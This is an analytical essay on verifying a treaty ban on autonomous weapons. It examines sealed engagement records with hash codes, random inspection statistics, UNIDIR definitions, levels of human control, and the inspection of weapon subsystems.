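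The copy of the identifier is the most direct evidence against the complaint about jamming, because it could reach the drone only over a working link. This holds only if the box also recorded when the copy arrived, which Gubrud and Altmann do not mention. Otherwise, the air force could have sent the identifier an hour later, when the jamming had stopped. The investigators now watch the video and see a hand on the firing control at 14:03:58.4.

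Suppose instead that the video shows a child walking beside the middle lorry, and that an official decides to remove the child before handing over the file. At 30 frames a second, the two minutes of screen video contain 3,600 frames. The official starts with frame 2,871, which the operator saw at about 14:03:34, six seconds before the commander approved the attack. The other 3,599 frames are still untouched, but the file now produces a completely different code:

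```
stored in June           9c41e7b2
computed from the file   c2716f0d
```

The official would have to alter many frames to hide the child, and altering even one breaks the match. Replacing the stored code would not help, because the treaty organization has had its own copy since June. The investigators cannot tell from the codes which frame changed or whether the change was deliberate, since a damaged disk would also produce a mismatch. They can tell the air force that the file differs from the one the console sealed, and ask for the original.

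Comparing the times would expose a command given after the shot, but it would not have caught the official, because in that case the command still came first. Suppose the drone fired by itself at 14:03:59.9 and the operator, seeing the launch on the screen, pressed the firing control at 14:04:03.0 to cover for it. The console would seal a genuine record of a person ordering an attack, and its hash would match in August, but the recorded time of the command would be 3.1 seconds after the launch. The treaty organization could rely on differences this small only if it knew that the two boxes' clocks agreed.

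### Who holds what

The state would keep nearly all of the information, while the treaty organization would have enough to tell whether the state had changed it.

| Item | Before an inquiry | During an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Video, commands and identity codes from the console | The state | The state shows them to the treaty organization, perhaps encrypted at first |
| Data generated by the weapon | The weapon, then the state | The state can show them as well |
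| Use-of-force identifier | Both glass boxes, then also the treaty organization | The treaty organization compares it with the record |
| Time of firing and hash of the weapon's data | The weapon's glass box, then also the treaty organization | The treaty organization compares them with the command time and the weapon's data |
| Physical keys | The operator and the commander | The identity codes connect the order with their holders |
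| Register of remotely operated weapons | The treaty organization | The treaty organization consults it |

Gubrud and Altmann thought this division would remove the main objection to inspecting software, since the state would never have to reveal how its weapons work. They wrote that a spy who stole the organization's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but they are stored with times, so a complete set of identifiers would show how many attacks a state had ordered and when. An enemy might learn something from a sudden increase. The delay between inspections would make this information less useful, because most of it would be weeks or months old by the time it reached the database.

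### Why states might accept it

Gubrud and Altmann explicitly assumed that states joining the treaty would accept inspections on their territory, share some data, record and preserve more than they otherwise would, and allow monitoring devices in their equipment. Their two conditions were that the scheme reveal only strictly limited information and not cost too much.

Altmann's 2024 article supports the condition about cost. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would need to add only the hash software, the glass boxes and a way for inspectors to read them. Suitable software is already widely used. Altmann expected the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is convincing for a large drone flown from a permanent base, but less so for the small drones that Ukraine and Russia have built by the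 million, because a secure box with its own sensor and clock might add noticeably to the price of each one.

A state that kept sealed records would gain evidence that it was following the rules, which it could use to answer false accusations and encourage others to comply. Today, a government accused of letting a machine choose a target can only deny it or publish its video, which may reveal how good its sensors are and which critics may dismiss as doctored. With a sealed record, it could show the video to a small group of investigators, who could confirm that nobody had changed it since the attack. This would help governments that expect to be accused unfairly much more than those that would rather keep rivals uncertain about what their drones can do.

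Gubrud also argued in the April 2014 post that the scheme could support rigorous verification whenever somebody suspected a state of using a fully autonomous weapon, and that this should be enough to deter such use. Gubrud did not estimate how likely a cheat was to be caught, so the claim about deterrence was an untested judgement about how governments would weigh the risk.

The proposal soon reached a United Nations board that advises the Secretary-General. According to the UN's *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014), Gubrud briefed the board on emerging technologies at its session in New York that March. Altmann's article reproduces Gubrud's diagram of the scheme from a presentation to the board that year. A month after the briefing, Gubrud wrote that the working paper had "not received wide recognition". The board later recommended a study of drones, covering openness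 about targeted strikes and ways to hold those responsible to account. Its call for new verification technology concerned weapons of mass destruction, and its recommendations did not mention sealed records.

Neither author thought a workable design would by itself persuade governments to negotiate. In *Stopping killer robots* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2014), Gubrud argued that the major powers would not seriously consider a ban without substantial pressure from civil society, because autonomous weapons could be militarily potent. Ten years later, Altmann still called political will the main problem and wrote that states would have to see a ban as serving their own security.

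## What the sealed records can prove, and how the scheme was revised

Altmann wrote in 2024 that sealed records could show whether states were obeying a ban "with an adequate degree of certainty". How certain they could make anyone depends on the claim. After a disputed attack, investigators might hope to establish that:

- nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it;
- the operator's command came before the weapon fired;
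- the console and the weapon had a working link;
- a person made a real judgement about the target.

If the clocks and glass boxes are reliable, the hash codes and times can support the claims about the file, the order of events and the link. The same records give only indirect evidence about the judgement, which matters most to people who want meaningful human control.

### Codes, clocks and links

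A matching hash is very strong evidence that a file is the one the console sealed. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the control room, because the console belongs to the state, which could feed it a staged video. Gubrud and Altmann claimed only that the trail would be "difficult to forge". The seal does make forgery harder, because a forger would need the staged video ready when the attack took place, before anyone knew whether there would be a complaint. The video would also have to agree with the data from the weapon, which have their own hash.

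Between inspections, only the state has access to the glass boxes. If its engineers could open one and replace a stored code without leaving a trace, they would have until the next inspection to alter the recording and store a matching code. In Altmann's 2019 article, the state regularly sends its hash codes to the treaty organization, which would leave them less time.

Comparing the recorded times is useful only if the clocks are accurate enough. In the invented attack on the lorry, the missile's recorded launch was 1.5 seconds after the command. If each clock could be wrong by a second in either direction, the missile could have left the drone anywhere from half a second before the command to 3.5 seconds after it, and the investigators could not tell which came first. The 2013 paper does not specify how accurate the clocks must be. For intervals this short, the clocks would have to agree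 to within a fraction of a second, possibly after months in the field.

Even with perfect clocks, showing that the command came before the shot proves only that it could have caused the shot. For example, a crew launches the Harpy towards an area where it finds a radar by itself. The launch order comes before the attack, so a Harpy would pass the test if investigators accepted that order as the command. It would fail only because the record contains no separate action by which a person selected that radar.

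A treaty would therefore have to specify how early a human decision can come and still count as meaningful control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for ICRAC, discuss a Dutch position under which commanders exercise that control while planning the attack. They consider it too permissive, because the weapon could then choose targets after launch, even among civilians. Under the Dutch position, a sealed record of the planning might be enough to show that a Harpy attack complied with the treaty.

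The weapon's copy of the identifier is good evidence of a link if the box also stores when it arrived. A missing copy is ambiguous, because if an enemy started jamming just after the command got through, a lawful attack would leave the same gap as an attack by a drone acting alone. As Altmann pointed out in 2019, jamming is also one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, since an autonomous weapon does not need a link. The evidence would therefore be weakest in the battles where a state had the most reason to cheat. The console could keep resending the identifier until the weapon confirmed receipt, but a late copy would show only that the link had come back.

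### The operator who approves everything

Gubrud and Altmann's strict standard requires commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians, determine that the military objective outweighs the harm or risk to civilians, and respect the other rules of the law of war, without relying even on the machine's "preprocessing of raw data". The operator, who selects and attacks targets by deliberate actions, must have "positive control" of the weapon, so that an unintended attack is nearly impossible.

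Suppose software proposes one target after another, each with a box drawn around a vehicle and a label that reads "military". One officer acts as both commander and operator, and approves every suggestion within a second, once to select the target and again to attack it. The records would look excellent, because each would show a hand on the controls, the code of a named officer and a command that came before the shot. The officer also has positive control, because the weapon fires only on command. But the officer fails the standard for commanders, since nobody can weigh the risk to civilians in a second by reading a label.

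The video would give investigators some evidence of this, because it preserves what was on the screen and how long the target had been there when the officer approved the attack. One quick approval proves little, though, because the officer might have been watching the same building for an hour. The sealed segment starts shortly before the selection and would probably leave that hour out. A longer segment would help a careful officer and make a careless one easier to identify, but it would also show the investigators more.

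A large set of records would be better evidence. An officer who spent one second on each of 200 new targets could hardly have studied them all. But the consoles seal a record only when there is an attack, so a rejected suggestion leaves no sealed record. A careful officer who rejects half of the machine's suggestions and a careless one who rejects none would both leave only records of approvals. To find out how often officers disagree with the machine, inspectors would also need sealed records of rejections, and neither the 2013 paper nor the later versions provide for them.

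People in the Geneva debate knew that having an operator press a button did not ensure human control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes's briefing paper for delegates to an experts' meeting, starts from the premise that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* explain how time pressure weakens judgement when a weapon will attack unless somebody vetoes it. Operators suppress their doubts, look for confirmation and fail to notice when expected evidence is missing. The guidelines cite the American Patriot missiles that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. An operator who has to approve attacks quickly, rather than veto them, probably faces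 much the same pressure.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, cites a Military Times investigation into an attack on a school. The likely cause was that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform, had processed stale data that still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a working school for more than ten years. The people involved deferred to the system. If a remotely operated weapon carried out an attack like this, a sealed record would show that a person had ordered it, and the state would have complied with a rule that people must decide. The record would also preserve what the operator had seen, which might help investigators trace the mistake to the old classification.

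Regulators of civilian AI have a similar problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss the European AI Act, which requires people to oversee some AI systems. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings. Requiring a camera, a key and a firing control amounts to a checklist. An empirical test for armed drones might put officers at their usual consoles during an exercise, give them some wrong suggestions and count how many they reject. Armies might not want inspectors in the room, but the test would measure judgement much more directly than a film of the officer's hands.

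The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the Geneva draft of December 2025, still calls for "context-appropriate" judgement and control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, one delegation supports provisions on traceability and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Sealed records would clearly help with traceability. They could also preserve evidence of automation bias, but somebody would still have to recognise it.

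### Attacks that leave no record

Altmann's 2019 article states that hash codes would let the treaty organization verify that the data it receives are "authentic and complete". This is right for a single file, because cutting out even one frame changes the code. But the organization could not use the codes to check that it had a record of every attack. An army could keep an unregistered drone, or fit a registered one with a second control system that bypassed the glass box. The database might then omit every illegal attack even if all the files in it were authentic.

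To find the missing attacks, investigators would have to start with evidence of strikes and look for matching identifiers. Altmann suggested in 2024 that they could collect information from witnesses and search the internet. Wreckage or behaviour on the battlefield might also indicate a particular weapon. If a strike by a remotely operated weapon had no identifier, the state would have to explain why. It might reply that the explosion came from an artillery shell, which needs no identifier.

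Matching would be laborious in a large war because an identifier contains a time but no place. A state that carried out 1,000 drone attacks a day would produce an identifier every 86 seconds on average. If witnesses could time a strike only to within ten minutes, about seven identifiers would fit, and investigators would need all seven recordings to see whether any showed the right place. In the 2014 post, Gubrud mentioned that the records might tie an attack to a place as well as a time. Adding places to the database would make matching much easier, but anyone who broke into it would learn where the state had been attacking.

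It would be easier to stop a state from deleting an identifier that already exists. Altmann asked in 2019 whether blockchain could play a role in the scheme, without describing how. A blockchain is a list in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Applied to the console's glass box, this would give the identifier of the *k*-th attack a third part:

```
UFI_k = (H(R_k), t_k, H(UFI_(k-1)))
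```

If somebody removed the identifier of the 57th attack, the third part of the 58th identifier would no longer match the entry before it. Inspectors could check this without seeing a recording. Anyone hiding the deletion would have to rewrite every later entry, including any that the treaty organization already held. The chain would not reveal an attack carried out without a glass box.

The box on the weapon also has to survive until investigators can read it. Kallenborn notes that Ukraine and Russia need so many drones because they lose so many. When a drone is shot down far from its base, the time of firing and the drone's copy of the identifier are usually lost, leaving investigators with only the evidence from the console. A state might also falsely report a drone lost to avoid handing over embarrassing records.

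A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own box in every attack, lawful or not. Altmann's 2024 article proposes that these drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack, where equipment would compute and store both hash codes. This saves some of the evidence but makes it less independent, because a state would need to tamper with equipment in only one place. The link would also have to work almost until impact, and investigators might have to infer the time of impact from the last data received. Altmann accepted that somebody still had to devise the rules for such weapons. This leaves a large gap in the scheme if cheap exploding drones carry out many of a war's attacks.

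Automatic defences need another kind of record, since nobody orders each shot. Altmann's example is the American Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. Gubrud and Altmann expected that narrow exemptions for such systems would not pose "particularly difficult challenges". The record might contain the time when somebody switched on the automatic mode, the supervisor's identity and the radar data on the incoming object. Investigators could then judge whether the object was a projectile and whether there was time for a human decision. In the Patriot cases, such a record might have shown what the crews saw and how long they had to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought milder human control might be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles, so a treaty may need only this lighter record for those systems.

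### The arithmetic of random checks

Gubrud suggested random checks in 2014, and Altmann's 2019 article added them to the scheme. These checks can catch violations that no outsider has noticed, and the chance of catching one is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a share *f* of a state's recorded attacks are violations, and that the treaty organization picks *n* attacks at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being lawful. The chance that all of them are lawful is (1 − *f*)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of meeting at least one violation is

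```
P = 1 - (1 - f)^n
```

If one attack in a hundred is a violation and the organization examines 300, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The formula assumes that the state has carried out many more attacks than the organization examines. If so, the chance is about the same for a million attacks as for ten thousand. If each recording lasts two minutes, an investigator could watch all 300 in ten hours.

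| Share of attacks that are violations | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

These figures assume that investigators recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only a share *r*, *f* in the formula becomes *r* × *f*. With one violation in a hundred records and a one-in-five chance of recognising it, 300 checks would find at least one violation about 45% of the time instead of 95%. *r* might be close to 1 for a drone that fired before the command, but it might be close to zero for the officer who approves everything, and then no realistic number of checks would help.

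The calculation also leaves out attacks with no identifier, because the organization can sample only the attacks in its database. States would probably also insist on an allowance for recordings they could not produce, since disks fail and control stations get bombed. If the allowance were 1%, a state that cheated in 1% of its attacks could delete exactly those recordings. The treaty organization would find about three files missing from a sample of 300, as it would expect from an honest state with some bad disks. A strict rule would have to require backup copies in a second place or treat any missing file as grounds for a wider inquiry.

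### What changed in 2019 and 2024

The later versions keep the sealed record and change the arrangements around it.

| | 2013 paper | 2019 article | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the treaty organization gets the hash codes | Inspectors download them | The state transmits them regularly | Inspectors download them, or the organization does so remotely |
| Which attacks it examines | Suspicious ones | Random or challenged ones | Random or challenged ones |
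| What the state shows | Selected details, perhaps from an encrypted file | The original data, on a later request | The original data, probably some months after the attack |
| Weapons destroyed in their own attack | No special procedure | No special procedure | The weapon sends its data to the control station first |

The biggest change is in how the scheme protects secrets. Under the 2013 version, most recordings would never leave the state's files. By 2024, Altmann expected states to hand over the data for each attack the organization picked, once the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. Altmann ruled out live monitoring because it would be too intrusive, might interfere with military action and could give an enemy useful information.

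Delaying the release of records protects some secrets better than others. After six months it rarely matters where a tank was, but the sharpness of a drone's camera and the way its software marks targets remain sensitive for as long as the drone is in service. The 2013 idea of revealing only selected details would protect that information better. A workable treaty would probably need both delay and selective disclosure.

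With remote download, each control station would send its hash codes to a national server, and the treaty organization would collect them from there through a secure channel. It could then get the codes soon after an attack, before the state had much time to tamper with them. However, a stolen database would then show how many attacks a state had ordered last week instead of several months ago, although Altmann still thought it would provide no useful intelligence. Because the server belongs to the state, inspectors would still have to visit the bases to check that the server's list matches the glass boxes.

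The 2019 article conceded that the effort "would not be negligible" and that the scheme would require more cooperation than earlier inspections, such as those under the CFE Treaty. Altmann later estimated that the extra cost would be negligible. The two claims are compatible, since a small share of a weapons budget can still mean a lot of work for inspectors and crews. In 2024 Altmann also wanted states to exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely operated weapons, and preferred that the treaty organization's own inspectors do the inspections rather than states inspecting each other.

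The 2024 article also suggested using sealed records before any treaty existed. A trusted intermediary would hold the hash codes, and a state could answer an accusation by releasing a recording and having the intermediary confirm that it was authentic. This may be the only use available to governments in the near future. The November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

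Voluntary use would prove less than use under a treaty. A state could seal only the recordings it was happy to show, and with no register of weapons or right of inspection, outsiders could not tell what it had left out. Voluntary use would still be useful in a dispute over one attack, if the state had deposited the hash before the dispute began. It would also give engineers some experience with the equipment.

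As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype or trial of the sealed-record scheme, even in simulation. In 2019 Altmann listed a test implementation among possible projects for AI and robotics researchers. In 2024 he wrote that the scheme still needed research, development and testing, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat and how to stop them. Researchers could begin by simulating the glass boxes, the software and the communication with the treaty organization. Later hardware tests would need help from governments, which have already worked together on ways to verify nuclear disarmament, for example in the UK–Norway Initiative.

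## Research for the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2022: what an inspector would have to check

Sealed records can show whether a person ordered an attack, but a treaty would first have to define which weapons need such an order and what counts as one. Most of the research that UNIDIR and others did for the Geneva talks covered how to define an autonomous weapon, how to test one and what the law of war requires of its users. UNIDIR wrote little about how an outside body would check that states were complying, but the definitions and rules that researchers proposed would largely determine what evidence an inspector had to find.

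### What UNIDIR wrote about verification

By 2021 UNIDIR had produced 15 studies of autonomy in weapons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarised them for the diplomats under six headings: definitions, the weapons' characteristics, the human element, responsibility, ethics and legal reviews. It has no separate heading for treaty verification.

Two papers in the series discuss verification explicitly but briefly. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer for the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts, has two sentences on it. The paper concedes that verification "has received insufficient attention" and suggests learning from the failed attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. That attempt broke down because the materials also had civilian uses and important states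 did not want to restrain their industries or expose commercial secrets. The parallel seems close, since software that helps a delivery drone recognise a lorry could also help a weapon find one.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (Vignard, 2017), the next paper in the series, has a longer passage on verification. Vignard asked how anyone could verify rules on code when it might be "near impossible" to tell whether the code was military, and doubted that states or companies would let inspectors read it. The paper concludes that regulating autonomous weapons would require new approaches to verification, perhaps using blockchain, but does not explain what the blockchain would record.

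This is close to Gubrud and Altmann's reasoning, but it adds that private companies develop much of the technology, so a government willing to open its weapons to inspectors might still need its contractors' permission.

The chair of the Group also raised "verifiability" in a discussion paper of September 2017. The word probably had its engineering sense there, because UNIDIR's primer mentions the paper in a passage about how governments can design, test and verify their own systems. The primer pairs verifiability with "scrutability", which means whether people can follow how a system reaches its decisions. Solving both problems would let a weapon's owner know what it was going to do, but would not give other governments any more information.

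The chair and the delegations submitted ten working papers in 2017. None of the titles in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* mentions verification, though titles are only a rough guide to contents. One paper, from the Netherlands and Switzerland, was about national weapon reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a campaigner's account of the session, Acheson (2017) reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and others considered them the best way to deal with autonomous weapons.

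*Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes*, a paper by a British campaign group also called Article 36, presents reviews as one way for states to carry out a legal commitment to human control under a new treaty. A state reviews its own weapons, so a review is not verification in the treaty sense, but it would produce test results and legal opinions that an inspector could ask to see.

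### Three kinds of definition and one loitering munition

UNIDIR's primer sorts definitions of autonomous weapons into three kinds, based on technology, the human role, and the weapon's tasks or functions. It does not cover what an inspector would have to check under each. The account below is inferred from the definitions. Its example is the Harpy, a radar-hunting loitering munition, meaning a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target.

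Under a definition based on technology, an inspector would open the Harpy and examine its sensors, computer and radio equipment. France's 2016 definition, which mixes technical features with the human role, covers only weapons that have no communication link with the military chain of command. An inspector who found a working radio link would have to clear the Harpy, even if the crew never used the link after launch. A radio link is fairly easy to check for, but a state could escape the ban by fitting a cheap radio. UNIDIR also worried that technical definitions would soon be out of date and that the same hardware can serve for defence or attack.

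If a treaty defined autonomous weapons by the human role, the inspector would have to examine what the crew and its commanders do. The Dutch government proposed in 2017 that a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself after humans decide to deploy it, and nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Under this definition, the inspector would have to find out whether the crew can call the Harpy back. A demonstration could show only that the recall worked on that day. If the treaty also required meaningful control, the inspector would need to read orders and intelligence reports and interview people to learn what the commander understood about the area before the launch. Armies would probably resist this more than letting the inspector look inside the munition.

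The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by function, as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It counts searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking a target as part of selecting it. The Harpy meets this definition because it needs no further order after launch. An inspector could confirm this by watching a test flight against a dummy radar, without reading any code. But this test is enough only because the Harpy normally operates autonomously. Another loitering munition might send back video and wait for approval in every demonstration, yet have a second mode in which it does not wait. The inspector would then have to search for a hidden software option, a task that Gubrud and Altmann had ruled out.

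UNIDIR also noticed that the word "select" is ambiguous. It can mean drawing up a list of target types beforehand, which people do and hardly any weapon does, or choosing among the objects present at the time of the attack, which many weapons do. Two inspectors could therefore watch the same test flight and disagree about whether the weapon selected its target. Under the first meaning, the crew of a Harpy could claim to have selected "enemy radars" before launch. UNIDIR had a similar worry about the American directive, under which commanders might name a whole area, or a class as broad as "vehicles", as the target and so keep the weapon in the semi-autonomous category.

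Some governments define autonomous weapons so narrowly that an inspector would have almost nothing to inspect, or so broadly that almost everything would qualify. The British definition covers only systems that understand "higher-level intent". The Harpy does not, and UNIDIR could not see how anyone would test for such understanding. The Swiss definition covers weapons that even partly replace a person in tasks governed by the law of war, which UNIDIR thought could include nearly every weapon now in use.

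UNIDIR suggested that governments use the three approaches in sequence. They would first agree on what role people should keep, then identify the tasks in which autonomy threatens that role, and only then discuss technology. That order is sensible for negotiators, but an inspector would probably have to work in reverse, because hardware is the easiest thing to examine and a commander's understanding is the hardest.

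### Why a pass-or-fail inspection is hard

Spazian and colleagues describe autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and call it "not a binary characteristic". A drone may have much freedom in choosing its route and none in choosing its targets. UNIDIR's primer gives the Patriot as an example of a weapon with several modes, from manual to fully automatic. It also warns that components that cannot select and attack targets on their own may be able to do so together. Inspectors who cleared a surveillance drone and a missile launcher separately could miss what the two can do when a computer connects them.

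A treaty can limit something that comes in degrees. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments could agree on how to measure range, which has a unit, but there is no agreed unit for autonomy.

Suppose an army launches two identical Harpies with identical software. It sends one to search four square kilometres for ten minutes, around a site where the crew knows there is a radar. It sends the other to search 400 square kilometres for two hours. The second has much more freedom, and its crew knows much less about what it will hit, but an inspector who took both apart would find no difference, because only their orders differ.

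A pass-or-fail inspection also needs a minimum standard. According to Acheson, the American delegation argued in 2017 that no minimum level of human control should apply to every weapon. That may be reasonable for commanders, who face very different situations, but without such a minimum, an inspector could not fail a weapon for having too little human control.

Software that keeps learning after an army deploys it is even harder to check. UNIDIR's primer points out that such a system soon differs from the one that engineers tested. During the 2017 session Mines Action Canada, another campaign group, asked how a national review could ensure that such a weapon stayed lawful. A treaty inspector would have the same difficulty, and hashes would not help, because the hash would change whenever the program learned something. Designers can avoid this by freezing the software before deployment. If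 a treaty required this, inspectors could at least compare the program with an earlier version, though the owner could still swap it between visits.

### From definitions to rules of use

By 2019 some researchers had put the definitions aside and were asking what a commander must do in a particular attack. Two of them, Amoroso and Tamburrini, wrote in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that no single rule would suit every weapon. They adapted a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The table's second column summarises their levels, and the third is an inference about the evidence an investigator would need for each.

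| Level | Who does what | Evidence needed after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The selection and the command |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | The full list of suggestions, and the choice |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | The suggestion, the approval and the time between them |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | What the supervisor saw, and how long there was to intervene |
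| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no one involved after launch | The launch order and the settings for the mission |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the normal requirement. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules that depend on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Level 3 might be enough for attacks on military targets that planners had already identified and mapped, or for attacks on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. Level 4 might be enough for defences such as Phalanx. Level 5 would be incompatible with meaningful human control. Loitering would always count in favour of requiring level 1 or 2, because it makes a weapon less predictable. A Harpy that found and attacked targets by itself would break the rules, but a loitering munition whose operator chose among the targets it found could comply.

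Amoroso and Tamburrini also describe how the Royal Air Force sought more human control over the British Brimstone missile. An early version could operate only autonomously, searching for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force called for a modification that would let a person pick the target with a laser. The modified missile could operate in either mode. An inspector could establish by examining it that a person is able to select the target, but would need a record of an attack to learn whether a person had selected the target in that case.

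Amoroso and Tamburrini discussed verification only briefly in their paper, as one of six elements of a future treaty. They suggested that states might have to tell each other which weapons they wanted to exempt from the normal requirement and on what grounds. They also took up Gubrud and Altmann's proposal that states keep records of each engagement and produce them on request. The declarations would give inspectors something to check the records against. For example, if a state had exempted a gun only for shooting down rockets, a record of it firing at a lorry would show a clear violation.

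The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in June 2019 and published the results a year later. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, locate the main problem in the fact that the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. They recommend three sorts of control:

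- limits on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may operate, and a way to switch it off;
- limits on the surroundings, for example using it only where there are no civilians;
- supervision by a person who can intervene.

Although these controls are meant to keep attacks lawful rather than to aid inspection, some look easier to verify than any of the definitions because they leave something to record. If a treaty limited a Harpy's search to 20 square kilometres and 30 minutes, the state could seal the mission file at launch, much as Gubrud and Altmann would seal the operator's video. Investigators could later confirm which limits the crew had entered. Wreckage far outside the area would suggest that the weapon had not kept to those limits. The file would not record whether civilians were present, so investigators would still need witnesses or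 satellite images to establish that.

According to Spazian and colleagues, UNIDIR's table-top exercises showed that the right degree of control depends on the weapon, the army's doctrine and rules of engagement, the target and its surroundings, the military advantage and the law. The exercises also indicated that weapons carrying out whole missions autonomously were probably still not feasible, militarily useful or lawful, but that limited autonomy in specific tasks could be lawful.

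If the right degree of control varies this much, an inspector would have to see the rules of engagement to judge an attack, and armies guard those closely because an enemy could exploit them. An inspector could check a fixed limit on area and time without seeing those rules, but such a limit would sometimes forbid a harmless attack over an empty sea or permit a reckless one in a town. Negotiators would have to choose whether to accept such errors in exchange for a rule that outsiders can check.

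### What a war-crimes investigator would need

By 2022, researchers were also considering what evidence investigators would need, and SIPRI published a chapter that year on investigating violations that involve autonomous weapons. A treaty inspector would need to establish only that a person had ordered an attack, while a war-crimes investigator would also have to establish what that person knew and intended.

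Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why criminal responsibility is difficult to establish. A conviction generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The possible suspects include the commander, the people overseeing the weapon, its manufacturer, its programmers and the officials who reviewed it. Each could point to their limited part in the decision and to the weapon's unpredictability, so a court might be unable to convict anyone.

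Spazian and colleagues list what an assessment after an attack must cover, drawing on an earlier UNIDIR study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). The assessment must explain why the weapon behaved as it did and why its use had the effects it did. It must also consider whether the people responsible could reasonably have anticipated those effects, took reasonable steps to prevent undue harm and followed the law.

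The video and commands in a sealed engagement record would help investigators judge what a commander could have anticipated, but much of the other evidence dates from long before the attack. They would probably also need the weapon's test results, its legal review, the operators' training records and any reports of earlier failures. A commander might say that nobody could have foreseen the particular fault. UNIDIR replies that all autonomous systems fail at some point, which may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. A court probably would not accept such a general warning as proof of recklessness.

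To explain the weapon's behaviour, investigators would need the software it was running during the attack and the data from its sensors. The 2013 scheme provides for sealing data that the weapon generates, but not for keeping a copy of the program. A state could also store the program and seal its hash with the engagement record. UNIDIR warns in its primer that it is almost impossible to trace how a large neural network, software that learns from examples, reached a decision. But with the original program and data, investigators could at least rerun the attack on a test computer, changing one detail at a time to see whether the weapon still chose the same target.

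## Inspecting parts of a weapon and recovered drones

In a February 2021 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt argued that inspectors may not need to read most of a weapon's software to establish who can fire it. Many experts had assumed that inspectors could be sure of nothing unless they saw the whole weapon, because a forbidden program could be hidden in any part they had not seen. Mittelsteadt, who cites Gubrud for this assumption, objected that it treats a drone as a single block, although engineers build drones from separate subsystems.

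These subsystems include sensors, navigation, communications, targeting and firing. Each often runs its own software, and an operating system coordinates them. A rule that only people may decide to attack concerns the parts that can make the weapon fire, so inspectors could examine only those. Mittelsteadt compared this with inspecting an iPhone, where Apple would much sooner show somebody the code for the torch than the code for the whole phone.

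### Open zones and closed zones

States would first agree on which subsystems to open. In an open subsystem, or "verification zone", inspectors could examine the code, the hardware or both. The rest of the weapon could stay closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that a quarantine zone contained AI and would check only whether it could send commands into the verification zone.

Mittelsteadt's scheme shifts the burden of proof from inspectors to the state. The state must show that the closed parts cannot reach the trigger, or the weapon fails the inspection, so inspectors don't have to search for a hidden autonomous mode.

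A state could separate the zones physically, with no connection between them. Or it could install a checkpoint, an interface that screens every command entering the verification zone and blocks those from unapproved sources. The checkpoint's code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. In a looser version, which Mittelsteadt calls a "centaur checkpoint", a navigation program in a closed zone could send the weapon target coordinates but not the order to fire.

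### From the trigger back to the operator

The main example in the CSET report is a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The state opens the subsystem that deploys the weapons and keeps others, such as fuel management, closed. The inspector checks the open subsystem for AI and then traces where its instructions come from. Mittelsteadt does not describe the drone's wiring, so the parts in this version are invented:

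1. A release circuit drops the missile from its rack. The inspector finds that only the weapon controller can switch this circuit on.
2. The weapon controller runs a short program. The inspector reads it and finds that it recognises no targets and acts only on a "fire" command from the checkpoint.
3. The checkpoint accepts coordinates from the closed navigation computer, but it accepts "fire" only with a secret code from the operator's console.
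4. The radio receiver passes on the console's messages. It can stay closed, because it does not hold the key needed to produce the code.
5. At the console, the inspector confirms that the code goes out only when somebody presses a physical switch.

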